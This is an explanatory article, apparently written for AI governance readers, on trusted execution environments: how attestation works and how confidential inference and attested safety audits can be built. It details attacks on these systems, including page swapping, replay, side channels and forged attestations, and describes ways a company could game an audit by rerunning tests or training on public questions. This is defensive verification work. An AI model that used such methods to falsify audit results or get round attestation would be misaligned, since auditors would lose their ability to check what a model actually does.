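# Trusted execution environments for keeping AI models and data confidential and for proving what was computed

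## What a trusted execution environment does

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated region of a processor. The rest of the machine should be unable to read or alter its contents, and the hardware can issue a signed report of the program running there. Intel, AMD, Arm and NVIDIA build TEEs into their chips, and the large cloud companies rent them out under the name confidential computing. *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing* (Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi, 2022) follows an industry consortium in defining the term as the protection of data in use with a hardware-based TEE. Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or network, but a program has to decrypt the data to compute on it.

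Most customers want a TEE because it keeps something secret. Some people who work on AI governance care more about the signed report, because it might let an outsider check what an AI company runs without taking the company's word for it.

### The parties

Suppose a company serves a language model on servers it rents from a cloud provider. A user sends the model private prompts, such as medical questions or unreleased source code. An auditor wants to know which model the company really serves.

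The cloud provider is the operator, the party with administrative and physical control of the machine. The company is the prover, because it makes a claim about a computation ("we serve the model that we tested"). The auditor is a verifier, a party that checks an attestation and relies on it. The user's software is also a verifier if it checks an attestation before sending a prompt.

On an ordinary rented server, all of this depends on the operator's good behaviour. A hypervisor, the program that divides one physical machine into several virtual machines, manages the memory of each virtual machine and can therefore read it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists the data exposed while a model answers: the prompt, the generated text, the model's weights, and the intermediate results it keeps for the conversation. Even if the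 operator is not malicious, a software bug or a stray crash dump can leak the same data, according to *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, an article on AMD's technology.

The user may distrust both the operator and the company, and the company may not want the operator to copy its weights. The auditor distrusts the company. If the company later moves the model to its own data centre, it also becomes the operator, and the auditor then depends on hardware held by the company it is auditing.

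### The hardware functions

**Isolation.** On a normal processor, the hypervisor can reach everything that runs with less privilege. With a TEE, the hypervisor still decides how much memory and processor time a program gets, but the hardware checks attempts to use the protected memory, including the hypervisor's. In AMD's design, a table records the owner of every 4-kilobyte page of memory, and only the owner can write to the page (AMD white paper, 2020). Intel's equivalent attaches an ownership bit to every 64 bytes. Software outside the TEE that reads such a segment gets zeros, according to *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023).

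**Memory encryption.** Those checks happen inside the processor, but the main memory sits on separate chips, and someone with physical access can remove the chips or tap the wires. So the processor encrypts data on its way out and decrypts it on its way back, with a key that it generates for that one TEE and keeps where no software can read it. The data are unencrypted only within the processor package. An observer can still see which memory addresses the program accesses and when, as Gloria Z (2026) notes in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*.

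**Measurement.** A hash function turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length. With a secure one, nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output, so a matching hash is good evidence of a matching input. The hardware hashes the code and configuration as they enter the TEE, and the result is the measurement. Intel's version hashes the address of each initial page as well as its contents, so the same code in a different layout gives a different value. For software that loads later there are running registers, which the TEE updates by the rule

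new value = SHA-384(old value ‖ hash of the new component)

where SHA-384 is a standard hash function with a 48-byte output and ‖ means "followed by". Each value depends on all the earlier ones. Software in the TEE can add to this record but cannot take anything out of it.

**A key in the chip.** A measurement is a number that an operator could make up, so the chip signs its reports with a private key, called the attestation key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and nobody can forge it without the private key. The attestation key gets its authority from a secret that the manufacturer burns into each chip's fuses. AMD derives the key from that secret and the version numbers of the chip's firmware, so a chip with old, vulnerable firmware cannot sign as though the firmware had been patched.

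The verifier also has to know that a given public key belongs to a real chip. It checks this with a certificate, which is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named party. The key that signed the certificate may need a certificate of its own, and so on up to a root key that the verifier already trusts. This is called a certificate chain, and for most TEEs the root key belongs to the chip vendor.

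An **attestation** is a signed report that contains the measurement, details of the platform and its firmware, and a small block of data that the program inside the environment asks the hardware to include.

### One attestation from start to finish

In the running case, with an Intel processor and the user's software as verifier, the process that Cheng and colleagues describe goes roughly like this:

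1. The operator starts the TEE with the company's software. The hardware hashes the initial memory, and each stage of the boot hashes the next into the running registers.
2. The serving program creates a fresh pair of keys. The private key never leaves the TEE.
3. The user's software sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. Without it, an impostor could answer with an old attestation, as AWS's *Get the NitroTPM Attestation Document* explains.
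4. The program asks for a report and supplies up to 64 bytes of its own. It can fit both items in by hashing the public key and the nonce together.
5. The processor combines this value with the measurements. A small Intel-signed program on the same machine, the Quoting Enclave, confirms that the report came from this machine and signs it with the attestation key.
6. The user's software follows the certificates from the attestation key up to Intel. It checks that Intel has revoked none of the keys and that the firmware is current. It then looks for its own nonce and compares the measurements with the values it expects.
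7. If everything matches, it encrypts the prompt so that only the holder of the new private key can read it.

The report includes the public key so that only the TEE that requested the report can decrypt the data that follows. Without the key, a dishonest operator could pass the nonce to an honest machine elsewhere, return that machine's valid attestation, and receive the prompt on an unprotected server.

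These steps don't stop the operator from loading a different program. Costan and Devadas write in *Intel SGX Explained* that a computer's owner can put any software into a TEE. The protection comes from the verifier, who rejects any measurement other than the expected one. Somebody must therefore know the right measurement and what the program behind it does. If the company's program copies every prompt to a log outside the TEE, the attestation will still be genuine even though the user's prompts are no longer private.

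The measurement covers only what the hardware or the boot process hashed, and the serving software often loads a model's weights later, as data. The attestation identifies the weights only if a measured program hashes them and adds the hash to a register or to the 64-byte value. By default, the auditor therefore learns which serving software started but not which model it served.

### Three guarantees that people run together

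A TEE can keep memory secret, protect its integrity, and prove which code was loaded. Descriptions often merge these functions. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, for instance, describes a memory encryption engine and then credits the approach as a whole with data confidentiality, data integrity and code integrity. Ménétrey (2022), in *Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments Demystified*, is more careful and compares TEEs separately on encryption, integrity (nobody can tamper with the memory) and freshness (nobody can put back an old copy).

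Encryption alone provides only secrecy. For example, while the company's server starts up, a page of its memory might record that the filter for dangerous requests is off, until the program turns the filter on a moment later. The operator cannot read the page, but it can copy the encrypted bytes before the change and write them back afterwards. The processor then decrypts them to a valid but outdated value. AMD's hardware encrypts the same data differently at different addresses, so bytes moved to another address do not decrypt correctly, but old bytes restored to their original address still do.

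More crudely, an attacker can overwrite a page with junk, which decrypts to random values, and the program usually cannot detect the change. A hypervisor can also change which physical page an address maps to. Costan and Devadas give the example of a program that checks whether it may release some data. The attacker swaps the page holding the "refuse" routine with the page holding the "disclose" routine, so a failed check releases the data.

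AMD's first two generations of this technology did not prevent such attacks because AMD assumed that the hypervisor might have bugs but would not be malicious. The third generation, SEV-SNP, adds the rule that a virtual machine reading a private page gets either the value it last wrote there or an error. The ownership table enforces most of this rule. The virtual machine enforces the rest by approving each page only once and never approving a second page for the same address.

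The rule holds against software. AMD excludes attacks on the memory wires of a running machine from what SEV-SNP defends against. Intel offers a stronger mode that stores a 28-bit message authentication code, a checksum that only the holder of a secret key can compute, with every 64 bytes. This detects altered bits but not replay, in which an attacker restores an old segment together with its old checksum, because the checksum covers nothing that changes with time. Cheng and colleagues say that Intel's design has no defence against physical rollback. Asad and Grunseid list replay among the kinds of tampering that the hardware detects, which is correct for a malicious hypervisor but too strong for an attacker with a probe on the memory bus.

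The auditor cannot rely on an attestation if memory integrity is weak. The measurement describes the program only as it was loaded. If the operator can later restore earlier memory contents or rearrange them, the program may no longer run as written, even though the attestation correctly identifies what was loaded. The user's data is also at risk, but less directly, because the altered program still has to leak it.

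The measurement and the signature prove which code was loaded, and memory encryption does not contribute directly to that proof. Users do, however, need the attestation to tell whether the cloud provider turned the encryption on, because they cannot see this from outside.

No TEE promises availability. The operator can always turn the machine off.

### Types of TEE

The main designs differ in how much software they enclose and in whose signature the verifier ends up relying on.

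| TEE | What it encloses | What signs the attestation | Where the certificates end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of one application | Quoting Enclave | Intel |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine | Security processor on the chip | AMD |
| Intel TDX | A whole virtual machine | Quoting Enclave | Intel |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | A separate image with its own kernel and applications | Nitro Hypervisor | AWS |
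| NVIDIA GPU TEE | A GPU attached to a confidential virtual machine | Security engine in the GPU | NVIDIA |

SGX, which Intel introduced in 2015, protects a region inside a single process, which is an enclave in the narrow sense. The developer splits an application in two and puts only the sensitive part inside the enclave. Costan and Devadas describe a medical image service in which the enclave decrypts and processes the images, while the code that receives and stores them stays outside. This design keeps the trusted computing base (TCB) small. The TCB is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. However, someone has to rewrite the application, and early versions of SGX had little protected memory, which makes it poorly suited to large models.

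SEV-SNP and TDX produce confidential virtual machines (CVMs), which enclose an entire operating system and everything above it. The company in the running case could move its existing server into one without changing the application. But the guest operating system becomes part of the TCB, so the verifier has far more code to judge. AMD uses a separate small processor on the chip for measuring and signing. Intel uses a signed software module that runs in a special processor mode, along with the Quoting Enclave from SGX.

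With Nitro Enclaves, the cloud provider takes over the chip vendor's role in attestation. According to AWS's documentation page *Cryptographic attestation*, the Nitro Hypervisor issues an attestation with separate hashes for the enclave's image, kernel and applications. It can also include hashes that identify the server that started the enclave and the certificate that signed the image. In debug mode, an enclave's hashes are all zeros, so a verifier can detect it. The attestation's certificates come from AWS's key infrastructure and expire after three hours. This works well for a company that wants to shield data from its own administrators, but a verifier who distrusts AWS gains much less, because AWS both operates the machine and signs the attestation.

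Large models run on GPUs, which a CPU's TEE does not cover, so NVIDIA added a TEE to its GPUs, starting with the H100. The GPU's TEE works only in combination with a CVM. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes how the GPU's driver, running inside the CVM, agrees on secret keys with the GPU and encrypts the traffic between them. The GPU has its own device identity key in its fuses and signs its own attestation report. The verifier in the running case would have to check two reports, one from Intel or AMD hardware for the CVM and one from NVIDIA hardware for the GPU, and a break in the CVM would undermine both.

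The H100 does not encrypt its own memory or the direct links between GPUs, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both. Asad and Grunseid, who work at the company Confidential.ai, measured an inference throughput loss of about 1 to 3% on well-configured Blackwell machines. They assumed the machines were secure and tested only their speed. Outsiders can't easily examine the security because most of the relevant firmware is closed. Gu and colleagues could not determine which of two components on the chip produces the attestation, because an NVIDIA talk and NVIDIA's patents give conflicting accounts. They argue that this doesn't affect security because both components are inside the trusted boundary, but it illustrates how much a verifier has to trust what NVIDIA says.

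### Proof without secrecy

Attestation is older than memory encryption. The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a separate security chip that holds a signing key and a set of registers. In a measured boot, each stage hashes the next into those registers before handing over control, and the TPM can then sign the registers' contents. Intel's TDX follows the same pattern with fewer registers, and in Cheng and colleagues' mapping, a single TDX register often corresponds to several TPM registers.

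The TPM provides evidence of which software the computer started, but it does not hide the running program. The operating system can read all of the memory, and in Costan and Devadas's comparison the TPM has no protection against someone who reads or rewrites the memory chips. The original design attested to all the software on the machine, which made the evidence hard to use because a verifier had to assess everything, including the operating system. Costan and Devadas count 17 million lines of code in Linux, with more than 100 security holes patched in each of the three years they looked at. Later designs reduced the attested part to one virtual machine and then to one enclave.

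TPM-style attestation is still in use. AWS offers it for ordinary rented servers, and the Nitro Hypervisor signs the result. AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* states that the two registers for the earliest boot code always hold constant values, so that AWS can update that code. A verifier can therefore check the customer's software but must trust AWS's part of the boot.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) can provide confidentiality by stopping the operator of a machine from reading the model or the data on it. Users want this for their prompts, and companies want it for their model weights. A TEE can also provide integrity by convincing an outsider, such as an auditor, that a stated program ran on stated inputs and gave a stated result. These two abilities are separable, although current products sell them together.

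## Deciding what must stay secret and what must be proved

Few projects need secrecy and proof equally, and a design that provides one may not provide the other. Before choosing hardware, a designer should write down what must be kept secret and from whom, what must be proved and to whom, and who controls the machine. In the running case, the answers differ from one relationship to the next.

| Situation | Who must not learn what | Who must be convinced of what | Who controls the machine |
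|---|---|---|---|
| A user sends a private prompt | The cloud provider and the company must not learn the prompt | The user, that the serving program keeps prompts private | The cloud provider |
| The company rents servers for its model | The cloud provider must not learn the weights | The company, that its own software runs unaltered | The cloud provider |
| The auditor checks which model the company serves | The auditor must not learn the weights or the users' prompts | The auditor, that the served model is the one the company tested | The company, or a cloud provider it pays |

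In the first two situations, the TEE is used for confidentiality and has to keep the operator out. In the audit, it is used for integrity. The company may own both the model and the machine and see everything in memory, while the auditor should learn only the stated result. The company can keep its weights from the auditor by not sending them, but it needs the TEE to give the auditor a reason to believe the result.

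Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, call the two concerns privacy and veracity. A dishonest cloud provider can look at the data, or it can run some other program and send back false results. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, divide the matter more finely and define three properties, each as a game that an attacker should almost never win:

- Execution integrity: the attacker wins by getting someone to accept an output that the loaded program would not have produced from its input.
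- Memory confidentiality: the attacker picks two secret inputs, sees everything the host machine can see while the program processes one of them, and wins by telling which one it was.
- Attestation unforgeability: the attacker wins by producing a valid report about a program, input and output that no TEE ever produced.

Because these games are separate, a platform can fail the second and still pass the other two. *A Formal Foundation for Secure Remote Execution of Enclaves* (Subramanyan, Sinha and colleagues, 2017) makes a similar division into integrity, confidentiality and secure measurement, and gives machine-checked proofs that an idealised platform has all three.

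The confidentiality game requires the two inputs to leave the same outward traces, because no TEE hides those by itself. The written goal should include this condition. For a request to a language model, Xie and colleagues say these traces include the length and timing of the prompt and reply, the rhythm of the streamed reply, and the token count. A user who asks a medical question can expect the TEE to hide the text of the question but not its length.

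### The formal model

*Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors* (Pass, Shi and Tramèr, 2017) describes what most of these processors have in common. Its model treats all the TEE-capable processors in the world as one ideal service with a single pair of signing keys. Anyone can request the public key, and machines registered with the service can also perform two other operations.

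It can **install** a program. The service stores the program with an empty memory and returns a fresh random identifier.

It can then **resume** the program on an input. The service computes

(output, new memory) = program(input, old memory)

and stores the new memory for the next call. It returns the output together with

signature = Sign(secret key; session, identifier, program, output).

Real hardware signs a measurement of the program rather than the program itself. The machine's owner passes inputs in and outputs out but can't alter the computation in between.

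The signature covers the program and the output but not the input, so, as with the measurement, the auditor learns which weights the company supplied only if the program includes their hash. Xie and colleagues use a variant in which the signature also covers the input. A designer has to check which version a product uses.

The memory also carries over between calls, so an output can depend on any earlier input. If the auditor wants a result from a clean start, the program has to enforce the clean start or report it.

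In this model, the machine's owner decides whether to resume a program and can install the same program as often as it likes. If the safety test samples the model's answers at random, the company could run the test twenty times and submit the best result with a valid signature. To prevent this, the auditor can first have the company send a hash of its weights, then choose the random seed, and accept only a program whose output depends on nothing but those weights and that seed. The hash must come first because a company that already knows the seed can try several versions of the model against it. Trask and colleagues cite a real case of such selection, without a TEE, in which one leading lab tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models, and then published the top scorer.

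Pass and colleagues don't claim that any existing processor meets their definition, and they leave it to each processor's designers to say which attackers it resists. In their model, stored memory is always the latest version, but the operators of some real machines can restore old memory by physical means, so a security proof in the model does not cover those machines.

Bayreuther, Berger and colleagues (2026) prove in *More from Less* that the 2017 model gives no meaningful guarantee that an outside party, such as a regulator, can rely on an attestation passed along by the auditor, even though anyone with the public key can check its signature. Some commercial TEEs do give this guarantee. For example, in one of the protocols that Pass and colleagues present, two parties compute a joint result, and the program inside each TEE accepts an optional extra value. If the caller supplies one, the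 TEE signs that value instead of the true result. Honest parties leave it blank, but the option exists because the security proof needs a way to set the output. An outsider who reads the program therefore cannot tell whether a signed result came from the computation or from the caller. Bayreuther and colleagues repair the model by moving this ability out of the parties' control. A verifier of a real system can take a simpler precaution and reject any program that will sign a result someone else supplies.

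### When the operator can see inside

Researchers had shown that an operator could often work out an enclave's secrets from side channels, such as how long a program runs or which parts of memory it touches. In *Sealed-Glass Proofs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2017) asked what a TEE is still useful for if it leaks. They proposed the transparent enclave, a model of a TEE whose contents the operator can see but not alter. As Pass and colleagues restate it, this model differs from the ordinary one only in that the program's entire internal state leaks to the attacker, while the signing key stays secret.

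A transparent enclave cannot keep a user's prompts from the operator. It can still support a proof about data that the operator already has. Russinovich, Fournet and colleagues, in *Confidential Computing Proofs*, describe the general procedure. Suppose the company wants to prove that its model scores at least 90% on a public safety test:

1. The company and the auditor agree on a program. It contains the questions, the pass mark and the hash of the model.
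2. The company loads the program into a TEE on its own machine, and the hardware measures it.
3. The company supplies the weights. The program hashes them, compares the hash with the agreed one, and runs the test.
4. If the model passes, the program requests an attestation. If it fails, the program produces nothing.
5. The auditor checks that the attestation comes from trusted hardware, that the measurement matches the agreed program, and that the questions, pass mark and model hash are the right ones.

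Russinovich and colleagues describe two properties that such a proof should have. It should be sound, meaning that nobody can produce it without data that meet the condition, and zero-knowledge, meaning that it reveals nothing about the data except that they meet the condition. Soundness here depends on the hardware. The proof is zero-knowledge because the hardware takes its measurements before the weights arrive, so the signed report cannot contain any information about them except that the test passed. Hiding the weights from the machine's host goes beyond zero-knowledge, and the company does not need it when it is the host.

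Leaks from a transparent enclave do no harm here because they go only to the company, which already had the weights.

Commitments also remain possible, in which one party fixes a value now and reveals it later, and the other can be sure it did not change in between. The obvious method is for the committer to give the value to its own enclave, which signs it at the reveal. Pass and colleagues note that nobody knows how to prove this version secure in their strict framework, which requires a protocol to stay secure alongside any other protocols that use the same signing key. Their own version requires both parties to have a TEE. The receiver picks a secret number and sends the committer only a one-way function of it, from which nobody can recover the number. The committer's enclave will sign a changed value only for someone who supplies the secret number, and the receiver has no reason to give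 it away.

Other tasks fail if the operator can see inside the enclave. Pass and colleagues describe a hospital that stores a database in a TEE on a cloud server. A program there answers statistical questions until it has used up a fixed privacy budget, then stops. In a transparent enclave, the program would still run correctly, but the cloud provider could read the patients' records from memory.

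Fairness can also depend on secrecy. Suppose a client and a server toss a coin over the network, and only the server has a TEE. In a protocol by Pass and colleagues, the enclave tosses the coin and sends the encrypted result to the client one round before it shows the server. If no result arrives, the client tosses its own coin. The server can cut the connection, but it has to decide before it knows the outcome. If the enclave were transparent, the server could see the result in time to let good tosses through and block bad ones, and its preferred side would come up with a chance of 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. An auditor faces a similar problem when a program on the company's machine chooses which questions to ask, because the company can see a draw it doesn't like and switch the machine off.

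Later designers adopted the transparent enclave as a cautious assumption. *Aggregation Service for Federated Learning* (2022) relies on the enclave only for correct computation, attestation and signing, and assumes that the host sees all the code and data. *Proof of Unlearning* (2022) adds that the random number generator must also stay hidden, because with several common signature schemes, someone who can predict the random numbers used in a signature can calculate the signing key.

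Many systems attest once, at the start of a session, and the program then authenticates its messages with a key it generated inside the TEE. This is unsafe if the enclave is transparent, because the operator can read that key and send false results in the program's name. Unless the hardware signs each result, the proof depends on keeping the session key secret too.

### Secrecy needs more from the code than proof does

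Gloria Z says "you can't have privacy without integrity." Memory encryption does not stop the program itself from sending data out, so the user has to know which program is running and that it will not leak the data.

Trask and colleagues note that if the software inside a TEE includes a remote login service, an administrator can log in after the attestation and change the code. A component that nobody outside has inspected can also copy the data elsewhere. They conclude that the operating system inside should have no remote login, keyboard or screen, and that the applications should have little or no ability to send messages out.

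A secrecy claim can consist largely of claims about code, as it does for AEGIS, a router built by Xie and colleagues that passes a user's requests to one of several language-model providers. An ordinary router has full access to every request and reply. AEGIS handles them inside a TEE, while login, billing and the choice of account stay on the operator's ordinary machine. The measured program contains a fixed list of provider addresses, and no message from the operator's side can specify any other address. Xie and colleagues treat this as a separate security property, which requires that the chance of a readable request reaching an address outside the list be negligible. Without this property, the operator could leave the encryption intact and have the TEE forward everything to the operator's own server.

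They kept the trusted part to 851 lines so that users could check it. To test whether ordinary tools are enough for this, they planted ten violations in the code and had two commercial coding agents look for them. One found all ten and the other found eight. That is encouraging for a program of this size, but a confidential virtual machine contains vastly more code, and a single missed violation can be enough to leak the data.

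Proof also depends on the code. An attestation of a badly written test proves little, and the remote login in the first example would let an administrator falsify a result as easily as steal a prompt. But the auditor has less to check than the user. The auditor must establish that the result follows from the stated inputs and that nobody can change the program while it runs. The user also needs to know that nobody can change the program, and must rule out every route by which data could leave, including those unrelated to the model's answer, such as error logs, crash reports and software updates.

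The user and the auditor also need to check the attestation at different times. Once the user has sent a prompt to the wrong program, a later check can't keep it secret, so AEGIS releases a request only after verifying the attestation. The auditor can verify an attestation days after the test, as long as nobody acts on the result before then.

Proof requires only the attestation key to stay secret, while secrecy requires both the key and the data to stay hidden. Anyone who has the key, or can certify a new one, can sign a report for any program without having the chip. Reports then no longer prove what ran, and an attacker can use a forged report to trick a user into sending prompts to an unprotected machine. How well proof can be separated from secrecy depends on the product. Intel's attestation key sits inside an SGX enclave, so a side channel that exposes the contents of SGX enclaves may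 expose the key too.

### Leaks, false results and extra hardware

People who favour TEEs for auditing sometimes argue that a TEE failure is less serious when the TEE is used to prove what was computed than when it is used to keep something secret, because a leak is permanent and invisible, while a later check can expose a false result. This is mostly right, though both claims have some exceptions.

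Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner sees nothing missing, and nobody can take the copy back. Some leaks do leave traces. Trask and colleagues cite a study that tested 31 language models and found strong evidence that benchmark data had leaked into the training of roughly half of them. But such evidence comes after the leak and does not make the questions secret again. Leaked benchmark questions do less damage than a leaked medical history because an evaluator can write new ones.

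A false result can be discovered only while someone has access to the weights, questions and random seed needed to repeat the work. If the company deletes the weights, the false result may never be discovered. If the company released a dangerous model because of a false pass, finding the error a year later does not undo what people did with the model. The asymmetry is therefore greater in whether a failure can be detected than in whether its harm can be undone.

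The advantage can even reverse over time. Someone who steals an attestation key next year can sign a report that looks like one from this year, unless a dated public record shows which reports existed at the time. But a hardware attack invented next year can't recover prompts that a TEE processed and erased this year.

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) present a design for running safety benchmarks inside TEEs. They point out that the parties could repeat each step on several kinds of TEE. This would strengthen the proof but weaken secrecy, because any one broken TEE could leak the model or the benchmark questions.

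Suppose there are three types, and an attacker can break each with a chance of 0.1, independently of the others. If all three hold the secret, it stays safe only if none of them breaks:

chance of a leak = 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, or 27.1%

If a verifier accepts a result only when all three confirm it, a false result requires the attacker to break all of them:

chance that a false result passes = 0.1³ = 0.001, or 0.1%

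With a single type, both figures would be 10%.

The benefit of using three types of attestation depends on the rule for accepting a result. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that each party could later choose which attestation to trust. A verifier who relies on one type again has a 10% chance of accepting a false result. If the prover may choose which attestation to present, a false result can pass when any one type is broken, and the chance rises to 27.1%. Requiring any two of the three to agree lowers it to 2.8%.

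The benefit also depends on the machines being independent of one another, and there are good reasons to doubt that they are. Gloria Z notes that tapping the memory bus is a fairly easy attack for a state that holds the machines, and such an attack can work against more than one vendor's chips. She also doubts that a treaty could rely only on vendors with headquarters in one country, where the same government might pressure all of them. For large models, an Intel machine and an AMD machine would both normally use NVIDIA GPUs, so one flaw in the GPU's protection could corrupt both results. If all three run the same test program, they also share its bugs.

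A small change to the calculation shows how much this matters. Each type's total chance of breaking stays at 0.1, but one shared flaw, with a 0.05 chance of occurring, now breaks all three at once. The rest of each type's risk remains independent.

| Source of the 10% risk for each type | The secret leaks | A false result passes all three |
|---|---|---|
| Separate flaws only | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| A shared flaw with a 5% chance, plus separate flaws | 19.2% | 5.0% |
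| One shared flaw only | 10% | 10% |

The shared flaw makes a false result fifty times as likely to pass. It slightly reduces the risk of a leak, because breaks that would have happened separately now happen together. These inputs are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. But for any plausible numbers, the chance of a false result can't fall below the chance of a flaw that all the types share. So a designer who wants proof should care more about how much the types differ than about how many there are.

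### A safety test with public or hidden questions

For a safety test, the choice between the two uses comes down to whether the model's owner may see the questions.

If the test questions are public, the auditor needs proof but not secrecy. The company can run the test on its own machine, where it can see everything, and the five steps above are enough. The auditor can accept inference code it has not read by treating that code and the weights together as the thing under test, and later requiring the same hashes from the system that serves users.

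If the test questions are public, however, the company can train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the model will then score well without being any safer. The attested score would be the correct output of the agreed program but would still mislead readers. Trask and colleagues cite evidence that such contamination inflates scores, and that the effect grows with the amount of contamination and the size of the model. Evaluators therefore keep some questions secret. Schnabl and colleagues include the secrecy of audit data among their security goals, also to prevent cheating.

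Keeping the evaluator's questions secret from the company changes the written goal. A transparent enclave cannot hide them, because the company may well control the machine and could then read each question from memory as the model processed it. All the requirements of the confidentiality use therefore apply again, including protection against side channels. The same TEE must also keep the weights secret from the evaluator.

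Trask and colleagues explain why a safety test is harder than the textbook case, in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their balances. The millionaires both read a short program, confirm that the TEE is running it, and send in their numbers. In a safety test, the code itself contains trade secrets. The company does not want to show its inference code, and the evaluator may not want to show how it scores the answers. Yet each side has to know that the other's code will not leak its data.

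One solution starts from the fact that any secret program consists of small operations that are not secret, such as adding two arrays of numbers. Each side may hide parts of its code, and software in the TEE confirms that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can use the network. Each side then reviews the code it can see, and the TEE runs nothing until both have approved. The party that sets up the TEE has only one special power over it, the ability to turn it off.

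Google, the non-profit OpenMined and several evaluation organisations tried this with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google model. The questions, which no model had ever processed, came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. They covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The test ran on Google's cloud, in a TEE that combined an Intel processor with an NVIDIA H100. Staff of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) encrypted the prompts and evaluated the answers. An earlier trial, in 2024, had used only the small, openly available model GPT-2 and five rows of test data.

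Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot also fell short of its own design. Rewriting Gemini to use only open-source components would have taken too much engineering, so some of Google's code was neither inspected nor included on the approved list. AVERI knew and accepted this. Outsiders cannot rebuild the exact operating system image because the build uses private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation.

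These gaps matter more here than they would with public questions. Trask and colleagues base the TEE's guarantee on the assumption that the cloud provider and the hardware manufacturer will not collude against the user. In the pilot, the questions were supposed to be hidden from Google, which also ran the cloud, supplied the uninspected code and checked the attestation. There is no sign that Google misused any of these roles. But keeping the evaluators' questions secret still depended considerably on trusting Google, which the method should eventually make unnecessary.

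An evaluator can avoid much of the difficulty by hiding the questions only until the company has committed to a model. The company first publishes the hash of its weights. The evaluator then reveals the questions, and the company runs them in a TEE whose contents the company can see. The company learns the questions too late to train this model on them, so the TEE only has to prove what was computed. However, the evaluator needs fresh questions for the next model, which may be too expensive if experts have to write them. The method is also unsuitable for questions that contain dangerous information, since the evaluator may not want to reveal them to anyone.

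The requirements for the two uses then compare as follows. A test with permanently hidden questions has to meet both columns.

| Requirement | Confidentiality use | Integrity use |
|---|---|---|
| Main adversary | An operator who wants to read the data | A prover, often also the operator, who wants a verifier to accept a false result |
| What the operator may see | Outward traces only, such as message lengths and timing | Everything except the attestation key and the randomness behind its signatures |
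| Memory integrity | Necessary, because altered code can leak data | Necessary, because altered code can produce false results |
| What the verifier must know about the code | Nobody can change it while it runs, and it sends data only to approved places | Nobody can change it while it runs, and the result follows from the stated inputs |
| What the attestation must identify | The program and the key that encrypts the user's data | The program, the inputs (usually as hashes) and the result |
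| When to check the attestation | Before any secret enters the TEE | Before anyone relies on the result |
| Side channels that matter | Any that reveal the protected data or the keys | Those that reveal the attestation key, or a session key that authenticates results |
| Effect of using more TEE types | More places from which the secret can leak | Fewer false results, if all types must agree and their flaws differ |
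| After a failure | The owner cannot recall the data and may never notice the leak | Someone can expose the false result by repeating the work, if the inputs still exist |

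## Keeping a model and its users' data confidential

A system can protect the company's weights without protecting the user's prompts, or the reverse. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security firm Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, includes one design in which the cloud provider decrypts each prompt on arrival and passes it to a TEE. This design can keep the weights secret from the provider, but not the prompts.

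When a company runs its own model on its own machines, it already has the weights, so the TEE only has to protect users' prompts from the company.

How a company hides a model's weights from users depends on where the model runs. If users reach it over a network, they never receive the weights and can learn about them only from the answers. If the company installs the model on a customer's own servers, the customer becomes the operator, and the TEE has to hide the weights from the customer as it would from a cloud provider. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that if a model has dangerous capabilities, the company may want to prevent even itself from accessing the weights, from the start of training.

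### From an empty machine to an answer

A service that protects both prompts and weights goes through the steps below. They follow Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design, with details from *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026), Meta's guide to a service that summarises messages and helps users write them.

1. The operator starts a TEE from a small image that holds a program for loading and running models. The image contains no secrets, because anyone with a copy could extract them, and it leaves out all software that the program can do without. Meta's image has no remote login and no network interface, only a few controlled channels to the host.
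2. The processor measures the image. Software inside the TEE then asks the GPU for its signed report and compares it with reference values from NVIDIA. If the check fails, Meta's virtual machine shuts down.
3. The program creates a fresh pair of keys. It sends an attestation that includes the public key to a key management service, which stores encryption keys and controls who may use them.
4. The service checks the attestation. If it approves the measurement, it encrypts the key for the weights with the program's public key and sends it back.
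5. The program copies the encrypted weights from ordinary storage, decrypts them inside the TEE and loads them onto the GPU.
6. The user's device requests an attestation with its own nonce and checks it. Only then does it encrypt the prompt for that TEE and send it.
7. The program computes the answer, encrypts it for the user's device and erases the request.

Steps 3 and 4 are called conditional key release. The operator carries every message between the program and the key service and may also store the encrypted weights, but it cannot read either without the private key inside the TEE. If the operator changes the program, the measurement changes and the service withholds the key, so an account with the right password is no longer enough to read the weights. The weights can be decrypted only by an approved program, which must not send them anywhere else.

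In Meta's design, the user's phone checks the CPU's attestation but not the GPU's. For the GPU, it relies on the check the measured software made in step 2. This saves work on the phone, but the phone cannot detect a bug in that check.

### Who holds the key to the weights

A company can use its cloud provider's key management service, which may already support checking attestations. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how this convenient choice can fail even when the TEE works correctly. An attacker who takes over the company's administrator account at AWS can find the encrypted weights in storage, edit the key's access policy, and decrypt the weights. The cloud provider could do the same without stealing an account, so a company that distrusts its provider gains little from a TEE if the provider also holds the key.

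The company can instead run the key service on its own machine. Nobody can then get the key by editing a cloud policy, but the company has to store keys safely, check attestations correctly and secure a connection over an outside network.

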